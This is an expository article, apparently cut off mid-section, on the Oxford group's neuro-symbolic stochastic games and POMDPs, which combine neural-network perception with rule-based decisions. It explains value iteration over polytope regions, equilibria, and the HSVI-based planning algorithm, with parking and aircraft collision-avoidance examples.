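# Neuro-symbolic stochastic games and POMDPs with neural perception: the work of Marta Kwiatkowska's group

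## Before 2022: checking games by computer, and what a neural network adds

Neuro-symbolic stochastic games and neuro-symbolic POMDPs are mathematical models of agents that perceive a continuous world through a trained neural network and choose their actions by explicit rules. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models one agent that acts in a partly random environment without seeing its full state. A stochastic game has two or more agents. Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Marta Kwiatkowska, most of them at the University of Oxford, have developed these models since 2022, along with algorithms that compute near-optimal behaviour in them. The European Research Council funded the work through the FUN2MODEL project.

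The models describe a design engineers already use. A car may use a neural network to locate itself and conventional code to steer. An aircraft may carry a network that advises the pilot to climb or descend, while fixed rules define which accelerations count as following the advice. An engineer would like a strategy for such a neuro-symbolic agent (a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action, or to probabilities over actions) and a guarantee of how well that strategy will do. The alternative design is a single network that turns raw input directly into actions. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) argue that separating perception from decision making simplifies design and training and allows smaller networks. The split also leaves the decision-making part in a form that older verification methods can handle.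 Kwiatkowska and Parker had been publishing such methods for stochastic games since at least 2013.

### Models, values and games

Those methods belong to probabilistic model checking. A model checker builds a mathematical model with every state the system can be in and the probability of every move between states, then calculates the answer from the model rather than running the system many times and counting the failures. The user writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the message arrives within ten steps with probability at least 0.9". Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* that the same methods can either verify that a requirement always holds or construct a strategy that makes it hold.

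The basic model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a finite set of actions, a list of the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A vehicle that tries to move left might succeed with probability 0.8 and slip diagonally with probability 0.2. To compare strategies one needs a score, and most of the neuro-symbolic work uses discounted reward. If the agent collects reward $r_k$ at step $k$, its score is

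$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \beta^k r_k$$

where the discount factor $\beta$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.8$, a reward of 1,000 that arrives after four steps counts for about 410, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. The value function gives, for each state, the expected score under optimal play.

Adding a second decision maker turns the process into a stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced for finite sets of states. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses an action in each state. In a concurrent stochastic game, the players move at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, and the next state depends on both actions and on chance. The simplest case is zero-sum, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

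Randomising is useful when players move simultaneously. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails; player 1 wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability $x_1$ and tails with probability $x_2$. Player 1's expected payoff is $x_1 - x_2$ against heads and $x_2 - x_1$ against tails. Player 1 wants the largest $v$ such that both payoffs are at least $v$. Finding it is a linear program (maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints), and the solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$ with $v = 0$. By the minimax theorem, every finite one-shot zero-sum game has such a value $v$, meaning that player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of at least $v$ and player 2 can keep that average from exceeding $v$.

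A concurrent stochastic game consists of many of these one-shot games, one in each state. The payoff for a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Those values are unknown at the start, so value iteration guesses a value for every state, solves each one-shot game using the guesses, takes the resulting values as the new guesses and repeats.

### What PRISM-games could do by 2021

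The group's tool for such games is PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM. Earlier tools for stochastic games mostly handled games in which players take turns and have directly opposed goals. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, added concurrent games and Nash equilibria, in which players have separate goals and none can gain by changing strategy alone. The computation is exact when the requirement covers a fixed number of steps and approximate when it has no time limit. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extended this work to more than two coalitions of players. Much of this work went into version 3.0 of the tool, which Santos (2020) describes in the thesis *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, with case studies including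 robot coordination, secret sharing and jammed radio channels.

In one case study, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the tool to analyse the ALOHA protocol, in which several users send packets over a shared channel. Simultaneous attempts lower the chance of success, and a user whose packet fails waits a random number of time slots before trying again. In the game, one user wants to send a packet before a deadline, and a coalition of two others wants to prevent it. The lone user's optimal strategy is to randomise the moment of sending at first, then simply send once the other two have sent their packets or the deadline is close.

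All of this requires finitely many states. Every variable in a PRISM-games model takes finitely many values, and the tool constructs the whole game before solving it. But a vehicle's coordinates and a neural network's inputs are real numbers, which is why Yan and colleagues call finite state spaces "insufficient for many real-life systems".

The obvious fix is to lay a grid over the continuous space and treat each cell as one state, but the number of states grows very quickly as the grid gets finer. Neural networks add a second difficulty of their own, which Matoba and Fleuret measured in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2020 workshop paper. Their network takes three numbers about an approaching aircraft and recommends one of five turning advisories. With 40 divisions along each dimension, about 5 per cent of the grid's cubes had corners that received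 different advisories, so a boundary between advisories ran through those cubes. With 200 divisions the share fell to 1 per cent, but the grid had eight million cubes, and the number of ambiguous ones rose from roughly 3,300 to 80,000. A cautious analysis has to allow for every advisory that might apply in an ambiguous cube, and the overestimate can compound from one time step to the next.

Michael Akintunde and colleagues at Imperial College London had avoided the grid. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) defines an agent that uses a neural network for perception and conventional logic to choose actions. Yan and colleagues later adopted almost the same agent. The paper's tool checks statements such as "this aircraft has a strategy that makes the encounter safe after $k$ steps". It translates the agents, the network and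 the statement into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a standard solver then searches for a starting state where the statement is false.

Verification gives a yes-or-no answer. The model has no probabilities, so it cannot represent a pilot who may or may not lose trust in the advice, and it has no expected reward to maximise. The number of steps must also be limited, because otherwise the verification problem is undecidable. Using discounted reward changes the question but avoids the need for this limit, because distant steps count for so little that an algorithm can ignore them and still bound its error.

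### How a classifier divides its input space

The later work by Yan and colleagues relies on a geometric property of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. A classifier of this type takes a list of numbers and gives a score to each label in a finite set. The label with the highest score becomes the agent's percept, the symbol that the network outputs for the current state. A fixed rule breaks ties. The arithmetic inside the network is linear except in the ReLU units, each of which outputs $\max(x, 0)$, leaving a positive number unchanged and replacing a negative one with zero.

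If we fix which ReLU units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and the condition "label A scores at least as high as label B" is a linear inequality in the inputs. A set of linear inequalities defines a polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces. There are finitely many on/off patterns and finitely many labels, so the percept is piecewise constant, meaning that the network divides its input space into finitely many polytopes, or regions, each with a single label.

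To find the regions, one can work backwards. The preimage of a label is the set of all inputs that receive it. Matoba and Fleuret start at the output with the inequalities that say the label has the highest score, and push them back one layer at a time:

- For a linear layer $y = Wx + a$, substitution turns the condition $b - Ay \ge 0$ into $(b - Aa) - AWx \ge 0$. One polytope goes in and one comes out.
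- For a ReLU layer, the method takes each on/off pattern separately. It puts zero in place of the units that are off and adds inequalities that state the pattern. One polytope can therefore become many.

The method then carries every resulting polytope back through the layer before, until it reaches the input.

A toy network with one input $x$ shows the steps. Its only hidden unit computes $h = \max(x - 1, 0)$. Label A always scores 1 and label B scores $2h$, so the network outputs B when $h > 0.5$. If the unit is on, $h = x - 1$, so the output is B for $x > 1.5$. If the unit is off, $h = 0$ and the output cannot be B. The input line therefore has two regions, and this calculation finds the exact boundary between them, 1.5, without a grid.

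The method can require a lot of computation, because a layer of $n$ ReLU units has $2^n$ on/off patterns and in the worst case all of them must be examined. Even in the small worked example in *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of methods for certifying neural networks, four polytopes at an inner layer become sixteen at the input. Many patterns never occur, however, and good implementations exploit this. The exact method also needs piecewise linear units. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) applies it to ReLU and to leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid produce curved boundaries, which have to be approximated.

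In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) use the example of a vehicle looking for a parking spot on a square plane with sides four units long. Its network takes the vehicle's two coordinates, has one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons, and outputs one of 16 grid cells. Fourteen neurons have 16,384 on/off patterns, but at most 106 can occur here, because each neuron switches along a straight line and 14 lines divide a plane into at most 106 regions. The exact preimage computation divided the square into 62 polygons, each labelled with one of the 16 cells.

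A perfect classifier would have needed only 16 squares. The 62 polygons show the network's output at every point, including its mistakes, so they are useful for a guarantee about the agent as built. In the basic parking model, the reward of 1,000 goes to a vehicle whose perceived cell matches the cell in which the network places the parking spot, so a high value there means that the vehicle will be perceived as parked, even if it is not. The perception task is also easy because the network receives exact coordinates, whereas a real car would have to start from camera images.

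The polygons also do not turn the plane into a finite game that PRISM-games could solve. Two vehicles in the same polygon produce the same percept, but after one move to the right they may be in different polygons and have different prospects. An algorithm therefore has to divide the regions further as it looks ahead, and it needs assumptions about movement and reward to ensure that each division leaves a finite number of pieces.

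### Parking and collision avoidance

Two test systems recur in the group's papers, and parking is the simpler one. A vehicle can move up, down, left or right, or park, and its perception network stays the same throughout. The game version has two vehicles and two parking spots on the square, and the single-agent version has obstacles and a larger plane of eight units by eight.

The other system is VCAS, a vertical collision avoidance system. Once a second it gives the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, an advisory about a second aircraft, the intruder. Its inputs are the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the ownship's climb rate and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The game version, in which both aircraft carry the system, adds the intruder's climb rate. VCAS is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and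 500 feet apart horizontally.

VCAS has nine advisories. The mildest is "clear of conflict". Others forbid climbing or descending, or tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the strongest require at least 2,500 feet per minute. VCAS has a small neural network for each advisory, and the previous advisory determines which network issues the next one. Each advisory suggests a few vertical accelerations. The group's models also assign the pilot a trust level from one to four, which can rise when the pilot complies and fall when the pilot does not.

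A neural network can replace a much larger table of precomputed advice. Matoba and Fleuret note that the original policy for a related system needs too many resources to run on certified aircraft hardware, and that small networks approximate it adequately with little storage. An accurate approximation can still be badly wrong in some situations. Matoba and Fleuret cite work by Guy Katz and co-authors, who found that a network of this kind does not always advise a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

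The networks in the group's experiments are small even by these standards. Akintunde and colleagues had tested their yes-or-no method on a two-aircraft VCAS whose networks each had seven hidden layers of 45 units. Yan and colleagues trained their own networks for the POMDP study, with a single hidden layer of 16 units. They probably used smaller networks partly because exact preimages can take a lot of computation in the worst case.

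The choice of a vertical system also matters, because altitude and climb rate change according to linear equations, which map polytopes to polytopes. The equations of motion for a turning aircraft are nonlinear, and Yan and colleagues point out that they would turn the polytopes into other shapes, so the algorithm would lose the finite representation it needs. Perception was not the obstacle for horizontal turns, since Matoba and Fleuret had already computed exact preimages for networks that advise on them.

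## 2022: games in which both players know the full state

Yan and colleagues introduced the neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game in 2022. It has two agents and a shared environment, whose state is a list of real numbers, such as the coordinates of two vehicles. Each agent has a percept and a local state. The local state comes from a finite set and can hold whatever the agent needs to remember. Each agent's perception function, a neural-network classifier, takes the environment state and both local states and returns the agent's percept.

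One step of the game has four parts:

1. Both agents choose an action at the same time, from the actions that their own local states and percepts allow.
2. Each agent's local state changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its local state, its percept and both actions.
3. The environment moves to a new state, which the old environment state and the two actions fully determine.
4. Each agent's network classifies the new situation and produces a new percept.

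All the randomness is in the local states. There are finitely many local states, so any state and pair of actions can lead to only finitely many next states, even though the game has uncountably many states.

In the parking game, a red vehicle tries to reach one of two parking spots and a blue vehicle tries to crash into it. Red's local state is the spot it is currently heading for. If red perceives blue as closer to that spot, and both are moving towards it, red chooses again between the two spots with equal probability. Blue's local state stores no information. Both vehicles receive the same percepts, which are the grid cells of the two vehicles, and a vehicle can park only when its perceived cell matches that of a parking spot.

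### What the players know

Yan and colleagues assume full observability, so a strategy can set action probabilities using the complete state, including exact coordinates, and not just the agents' percepts. It can therefore prescribe different actions at two positions with the same percept, and a real vehicle could not follow such a strategy from its current percept alone. The network's percepts still determine which actions are available, how the local states change and, in the parking game, the vehicles' rewards.

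The group assumed full observability for practical reasons. A game with partial information is easy to define, since the only added requirement is that a strategy be the same in indistinguishable states. Solving it is much harder, and the group knew of no general algorithm for computing values and strategies in such games. They also expected the fully observable version to be useful later, because an existing technique converts a game with hidden information into a fully observable game whose states are beliefs, which form a continuous space.

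### The minimax update

Player 1 maximises the expected discounted reward and player 2 minimises it. The update is the one from finite games. Given a current estimate $V$ of the value function, the payoff for actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a_1,a_2) = r(s,a_1,a_2) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V(s')$$

The new estimate at $s$ is the value of the one-shot game with these payoffs, also called a matrix game:

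$$[TV](s) = \max_{u_1}\min_{u_2}\sum_{a_1,a_2} u_1(a_1)\,u_2(a_2)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' probabilities over their actions. With uncountably many states, an algorithm cannot apply this update one state at a time. It is also not obvious that the game has a value, because the minimax theorem covers only finite one-shot games.

Yan and colleagues deal with both problems by restricting the model:

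- **Perception.** For fixed local states, the percept must be piecewise constant in the environment state. A ReLU classifier qualifies.
- **Rewards.** The reward for each pair of actions must be piecewise constant too.
- **Dynamics.** Take any finite division of the environment into regions. For each pair of actions, it must be possible to cut the environment into finitely many pieces, each of which moves entirely into one region.

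They also require the regions and functions to be Borel measurable, which excludes sets too irregular to have a probability. Under these conditions the game belongs to a class that P. Kumar and T.-H. Shiau had already studied, and their theorems imply that the value exists. The value function $V^*$ is the only bounded function that the update leaves unchanged. Because of discounting, two estimates that differ by at most $d$ differ by at most $\beta d$ after one update, so the iteration converges to $V^*$ from any starting estimate.

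The restrictions also ensure that every estimate has a finite description. Suppose the current estimate is constant on each of finitely many regions. We can then divide the state space into finitely many pieces so that all states in a piece have the same available actions and rewards, and move into the same regions with the same probabilities. Those states have the same payoff matrix, so the new estimate is constant on each piece.

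The exact value function may still need infinitely many regions, as Yan and colleagues note in the 2024 version of the paper. Suppose, for example, that a position $x$ in $[0,1]$ doubles at each step, with 1 subtracted if $x$ was at least 0.5, and that the reward is 1 while $x$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.5, the value is exactly $2x$. The successive estimates are step functions that get arbitrarily close to this line, but the number of regions doubles each time, from two to four to eight and so on.

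### Value iteration over regions

The algorithm starts from the regions on which percepts and rewards are constant, with an estimate of zero everywhere. Each iteration then does the following:

1. For every pair of actions, compute the preimages of the current regions under the move, and use them to split the starting regions.
2. Take one state from each piece and build its payoff matrix.
3. Solve the matrix game by linear programming and assign the result to the whole piece.
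4. Compare the new estimate with the old one, and stop if the difference is below a chosen tolerance.

The last round of matrix games also gives an approximately optimal strategy for each player.

A simple example shows what the splitting does. The players have no choices, so every payoff matrix has a single entry and there is no game to solve. A position $x$ lies in $[0,3]$, and the percept is "right" if $x$ exceeds 1.5 and "left" otherwise. Each step adds 1 to $x$ unless that would take it above 3, in which case $x$ doesn't change. The reward is 10 per step while the percept is "right", and the discount factor is 0.6.

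The first update uses the two perceptual regions and gives 0 on the left and 10 on the right. For the second, the algorithm computes which positions on the left reach the right in one move. These are the positions above 0.5, so $[0,1.5]$ splits at 0.5. No further splits occur, because all of $[0,0.5]$ moves into $(0.5,1.5]$, all of $(0.5,1.5]$ moves into $(1.5,3]$, and no position leaves $(1.5,3]$.

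| Update | $[0,0.5]$ | $(0.5,1.5]$ | $(1.5,3]$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 11.76 | 21.76 |
| Limit | 9 | 15 | 25 |

The limits are easy to check. On the right, the agent collects 10 forever, which is worth $10/(1-0.6)=25$. One step away, the value is $0.6\times25=15$, and two steps away it is $0.6\times15=9$. The positions 0.4 and 0.6 both have the percept "left", but their values are 9 and 15.

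The table also shows a weakness in the stopping test. The fourth update changes each value by 2.16, yet each is still 3.24 short of its limit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a small last change does not guarantee an equally small error. The standard correction bounds the remaining error by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the largest last change, which is 1.5 times at a discount factor of 0.6. But that requires the true largest change, and Yan and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates at a finite set of points, which could miss a region where the estimates differ more.

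### Policy iteration

Value iteration solves a matrix game for every region at every iteration. Policy iteration, the main alternative, repeatedly evaluates and improves an explicit strategy. For Markov decision processes it usually needs fewer iterations than value iteration, but the classic versions for games have drawbacks. Hoffman and Karp's method solves a full Markov decision process at each iteration. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method avoids this, but it still solves matrix games and can oscillate without converging.

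Dimitri Bertsekas had found a way to avoid these problems for finite games, and Yan and colleagues extended it to continuous states under the name Minimax-action-free policy iteration. The method separates the maximising from the minimising. During the computation, player 2 acts as a follower who sees player 1's probabilities and responds to them. Each step can then perform any one of four updates, evaluating or improving either player's strategy.

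To prevent oscillation, the algorithm keeps two value estimates for each player, one from the latest evaluation and one from the latest improvement. Player 1's updates use the smaller of player 2's two estimates, and player 2's updates use the larger of player 1's. A constant $\gamma$, chosen so that $\gamma > 1$ and $\gamma\beta < 1$, splits the discounting between the players. Player 1's updates shrink differences between estimates by a factor of $1/\gamma$, and player 2's by $\gamma\beta$. With $\beta=0.6$ and $\gamma=1.25$, the factors are 0.8 and 0.75. Yan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true value in any order of updates, provided both players' evaluations and improvements keep recurring.

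Player 2's estimates are harder to represent finitely because they depend on player 1's probabilities as well as on the state. They are constant in the state within each region and piecewise linear in the probabilities, so a finite list of vectors can store them.

Avoiding matrix games may save less computation than expected, because Player 1 still has to maximise a piecewise linear function over all probability distributions in every region, and extracting the final pair of strategies requires solving one more round of minimax problems. Yan and colleagues expect the method to need less computation and run faster than the alternatives, but they do not report running it. They also say it is harder to implement, since it needs several divisions of the state space per iteration and a distributed, asynchronous program.

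### The parking experiment

Yan and colleagues ran value iteration on the parking game using a Python prototype. Red earns 1,000 per step when it perceives itself at its chosen spot and blue elsewhere, and 500 when it perceives both there. If it perceives both in the same cell anywhere else, it loses 1,000. The discount factor was 0.6 and the tolerance was one millionth. The program stopped after 46 iterations, which took 3,825 seconds, a little over an hour.

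For each of red's two possible targets, the final division had 4,096 regions, the product of two 8-by-8 grids, one for each vehicle's position. The percepts distinguish only 16 cells per vehicle, but vehicles move half a unit at a time, so looking ahead cuts each cell into quarters. Further cuts fall on the same lines, so the division stops growing.

That neat outcome depends heavily on the perception function. Yan and colleagues describe both a ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons and a linear-regression classifier whose boundaries form a perfect grid, but the experiment used only the classifier. A trained network's boundaries are slanted and irregular, and shifting them by half a unit would not line them up with one another, so a run with the network would probably produce far more regions. The experiment shows that the algorithm works on a continuous game with four coordinates, but not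 that it works with even a tiny neural network.

Some of the computed behaviour looks strange at first. In one part of the square, red cannot avoid a crash but still drives away from blue, because discounting gives a later crash less weight. In another, red moves right to trigger the rule that lets it choose a new parking spot at random. The first strategy applies to a square half a unit wide, so it uses the kind of positional detail that the percepts leave out.

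### Players with different goals

Two pilots both want to avoid a crash, so a model in which one of them wants it describes them poorly, even if it is a cautious basis for planning. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gave each agent its own reward. Xiaoming Duan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University joined the group for this paper. The players still know the full state, and each maximises its total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. The number of steps was limited partly because nobody knew whether Nash equilibria always exist in concurrent stochastic games without a limit.

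The paper covers Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player expects to gain by disobeying. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of three cars at an intersection, where the second car's path conflicts with those of the other two. A car earns 5 for going without an accident and loses 5 for yielding while another goes. If a signal lets the second car go half the time and the other two go the rest of the time, every car averages zero. Cars that randomise independently cannot achieve this, because they would sometimes all go at once.

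A game can have many equilibria, so Yan and colleagues look for one with the greatest social welfare, the sum of the players' expected rewards. They also require the equilibrium to be subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if the players followed those strategies.

The usual method, backward induction, starts at the last step and picks the best equilibrium at each point on the way back. Yan and colleagues prove that this can lead to arbitrarily low social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. In their two-step example, the final position has one equilibrium with payoffs of 0 for player 1 and 8 for player 2, and another with payoffs of 5 and 2. Backward induction picks the first because its total is higher. But player 1, expecting 0 there, makes a different first move that gives player 1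 a payoff of 1 and can leave player 2 with an arbitrarily low one. If player 2 gets −99, the total is −98. If the players had settled on the second equilibrium, player 1 would have moved to the final position and the total would have been 7.

An exact method has to consider all the steps together. Yan and colleagues fix one starting state and build the tree of everything that can happen from there, running the neural network at each state to get the percepts. They write a single optimisation problem whose variables are the action probabilities and expected rewards throughout the tree. The constraints require that no player can gain by deviating at any point, and the objective is the total reward at the start. The problem is nonlinear because it multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown expected rewards.

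Because the network runs outside the optimisation, it can be of any type or size, and neither perception nor rewards have to be piecewise constant. However, the answer holds only for one starting state and a limited number of steps, and the problem grows exponentially with the number of steps.

For larger problems, the paper proposes an approximation called frozen subgame improvement. It starts from any subgame-perfect equilibrium, which backward induction can supply, and picks one path through the tree. It then freezes the behaviour everywhere off that path, solves the smaller problem that remains, and repeats with another path. Each round yields another equilibrium and never lowers social welfare. The method can stop short of the best equilibrium because it improves one path at a time and may miss improvements that require changing two paths together.

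### Parking and aircraft with equilibria

The parking test for this method used two vehicles on a discrete 5-by-4 grid, with percepts that give their exact cells, so it tests the equilibrium algorithms but not neural perception. Each vehicle loses 1 per step until it parks. With only this reward, backward induction and frozen subgame improvement found the same Nash equilibrium, with a total of −5.0. A second version added a bonus of 5.5 for the second vehicle if it visited a certain cell early on. Frozen subgame improvement then found an equilibrium with a total of −4.5, while backward induction returned the same plan as before.

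For correlated equilibria over eight steps, both methods reached a value of −1.5. With six steps, backward induction gave a plan worth −2.5, in which the second vehicle collected the bonus and the first took the nearest spot, which left the second too little time to reach the other spot. Frozen subgame improvement found a better plan in which both vehicles parked. These models had fewer than 400 states, and each improvement run took under four seconds.

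The aircraft test did use neural networks, of the same size as those in the VCAS study by Akintunde and colleagues. In the first version, the reward for both aircraft is their vertical separation at a chosen moment. Yan and colleagues compared the equilibrium with a zero-sum game in which the intruder tries to reduce that separation, and found that the equilibrium strategies reached a safe distance sooner. This is expected when both pilots want the same thing, but it shows how much a worst-case analysis can understate what two cooperating aircraft can do.

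The second version added trust and fuel. The aircraft started 50 feet apart vertically and were already separating. With two seconds until they lost horizontal separation, the equilibrium took them to 82 feet, still inside the 100-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. With three seconds they reached 123 feet, and with four seconds, 199 feet. The pilots always followed the advisories in the two shorter cases, but in the four-second case they ignored 20 to 25 per cent of them, even though doing so could lower their trust level.

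Yan and colleagues connect the ignored advisories with lower fuel use, but the reward function may offer a simpler explanation. Up to 200 feet, the agents' reward increases with separation and trust, and acceleration is not penalized. Beyond 200 feet, those rewards stop and acceleration is penalized. To keep receiving the rewards, an agent should therefore stay just below 200 feet, for example at 199. The strategy is optimal for this reward function, but an airline might want a different one.

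Most of the computing time went into unfolding the tree. In the largest case, with four seconds of flight and uncertain changes in both pilots' trust, the model had 36,639 states and took 1,497 seconds to build. Backward induction then took 26.7 seconds for a Nash equilibrium and 5.8 seconds for a correlated one. Each additional second of flight multiplied the number of states by roughly eight to thirteen.

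## 2023 to 2024: planning for one agent that knows only what its network reports

In the 2022 games, a strategy could use exact coordinates, which the agents' networks never output. *Point-based Value Iteration for Neuro-Symbolic POMDPs* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) instead considers a single agent that has to act without seeing its exact position. The agent still moves through a continuous environment, and its network still sorts positions into finitely many percepts.

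### Beliefs

A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only an observation produced by the current state, not the state itself. Its strategy may depend on everything it has observed and done, a record that grows with every step. A belief summarises this record as a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. For discounted rewards, some optimal strategy depends only on the current belief.

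The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It moves every possible state forward according to the action, discards the results that conflict with the new observation, and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. In the earlier example, a position on a line grows by 1 at each step, and the agent perceives "left" up to 1.5. Suppose the agent perceives "left" and considers 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely. One step later these positions have become 1.4 and 1.6, so the agent can tell from its next percept which one was correct.

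In a neuro-symbolic POMDP, the agent sees its own state, which consists of its local state and its percept, but not the environment state. Its belief covers only positions that the network would label with the current percept. Unlike in the 2022 games, the environment can move at random, provided each move has finitely many possible outcomes. For example, a parking vehicle sometimes slips diagonally.

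The same position and local state always give the same percept, so the network's mistakes are systematic and the agent can allow for them. If the network labels a strip of cell 7 as cell 6, an agent that perceives cell 6 includes that strip in its belief, because the belief update uses the network's actual preimages.

### The value as a maximum of averages

Suppose the agent on the line can end the process before its first move by accepting a payment of 12. With the earlier rewards, refusing is worth 9 from position 0.4 and 15 from 0.6. If the agent gives position 0.4 a probability of $p$, refusing is worth $9p + 15(1-p)$ on average, so the agent should refuse when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 1/2$, an agent that could see its position would accept from 0.4 and refuse from 0.6, for an average of 13.5 instead of 12.

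Each plan has a value at every position. Refusing is worth 9, 15 or 25, depending on the region, and accepting is worth 12 everywhere. A function of this kind is an α-function, and the value of a belief is the largest average that any α-function in a set $\Gamma$ achieves:

$$V(s_A,b)=\max_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\int \alpha(s_A,s_E)\,b(s_E)\,ds_E$$

Here $s_A$ is the agent's state and $s_E$ is the hidden environment state. The average comes before the maximum because the agent must commit to one plan for all the positions it considers possible, although the plan can react to later percepts. Each average is linear in the belief, so their maximum is convex.

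The idea comes from *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* (2006), in which Porta, Vlassis and colleagues built α-functions from Gaussians. Smooth curves fit a classifier's sharp boundaries badly, so Yan and colleagues use functions that are constant on polytopes. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Continuous State and Observation POMDPs* (2012) had already given exact updates at selected beliefs, even for continuous observations. A finite set of percepts avoids the complication of continuous observations.

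Under restrictions much like those for the games, each round of value iteration turns a finite set of piecewise-constant α-functions into another finite set, and repeated rounds converge to the true value. The problem is how quickly these sets can grow. A new plan consists of a first action and one old α-function for every agent state that might follow, so $|\Gamma|$ functions become $|Act|\cdot|\Gamma|^{|S_A|}$. The 4-by-4 parking model has five actions and 32 agent states (two parking spots times 16 percepts). Starting from one function, the first round produces five and the second produces $5^{33}$, which is more than $10^{23}$.

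### NS-HSVI: closing a gap from both sides

Point-based methods avoid this explosion by updating the value only at selected beliefs. NS-HSVI adapts one of them, heuristic search value iteration, which Smith and Simmons published in 2004 for POMDPs with finitely many states. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and narrows the gap between them at the agent's initial belief.

The lower bound is the maximum over a stored set of α-functions. The set starts with one constant function, a worst-case estimate for an agent that repeats a single action forever. Each update adds an α-function that raises the bound at the selected belief by at least as much as a full round of value iteration would. Since the new function has a value at every position, it can raise the bound at other beliefs too.

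The upper bound is a list of beliefs, each paired with a number that the value there cannot exceed. Because the value is convex, its value at an equal mix of two stored beliefs is at most the average of their two numbers. With finitely many states this is enough, since every belief is a mix of beliefs that are certain of one state. With infinitely many positions, no finite list can produce every belief by mixing. The algorithm therefore adds a distance term, based on a proof that the values of two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ with the same agent state differ by at most

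$$\tfrac{1}{2}(U-L)\int |b(s_E)-b'(s_E)|\,ds_E$$

where $U$ and $L$ are upper and lower limits on any possible value. To bound the value of a new belief, the algorithm finds the mix of stored beliefs with the lowest total of averaged numbers and distance.

This distance ignores how far apart positions are. If two beliefs each put all their probability on a single position, and those positions are a millimetre apart, the beliefs do not overlap, so the formula allows their values to differ by the full $U-L$. A stored belief therefore gives almost no upper-bound information about a slightly shifted copy of itself.

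The search begins at the initial belief and works forward. At depth $t$, with a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, it does the following:

1. If the gap between the bounds is at most $\varepsilon/\beta^t$, turn back.
2. Choose the action with the highest upper bound, and update both bounds at the current belief.
3. For each agent state that could follow, take the part of its gap that exceeds the tolerance for the next depth, and multiply it by the probability of that agent state.
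4. Continue from the belief with the largest result, and update the current belief again on the way back.

Exploring an optimistically chosen action raises the lower bound if the action is as good as it looks, and otherwise reduces the action's upper bound until another looks better. The tolerance grows with depth because discounting reduces the effect of distant errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the tolerance is about 0.087 at depth 20.

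Yan and colleagues prove that the search terminates for any positive $\varepsilon$. At that point the true value of the initial belief lies between two bounds at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and a strategy that looks one step ahead using the lower bound achieves a value within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. They give no limit on the number of iterations, which depends on the initial belief and the beliefs the search visits.

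### Updating a region at a time

A new α-function needs a value at every one of infinitely many positions. NS-HSVI computes these values region by region, much as value iteration did for the games, but it does so only for perceptual regions to which the current belief gives positive probability. Everywhere else the new function takes the trivial value $L$. For a chosen action, the update of one region has four parts:

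- **Image.** Move the whole region forward under each possible outcome of the action.
- **Split.** Cut the moved regions wherever the percept changes, or wherever the old α-function for that percept changes value.
- **Preimage.** Carry the cuts back to the original region.
- **Product.** Overlay the cuts from all outcomes, along with the boundaries between different rewards.

As in the games, one calculation then gives the value for a whole piece. Suppose an action has two outcomes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. If the first takes a piece into a region worth 5 and the second takes it into a region worth 20, the average is $0.4\times5+0.6\times20=14$. For a neighbouring piece with the same second outcome but a first outcome worth 10, the average is 16. The full update also discounts this average and adds the immediate reward.

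### Particles or regions

A computer also needs a finite description of the belief. A particle belief is a list of exact positions with probabilities. It makes every average a short sum, and a linear program gives the upper bound, so the termination theorem applies in full. But if the agent's true position is not on the list, the network may output a percept that has probability zero under the belief, and Bayes' rule then cannot update the belief. The standard remedy is to resample the particles, which can require a great many particles.

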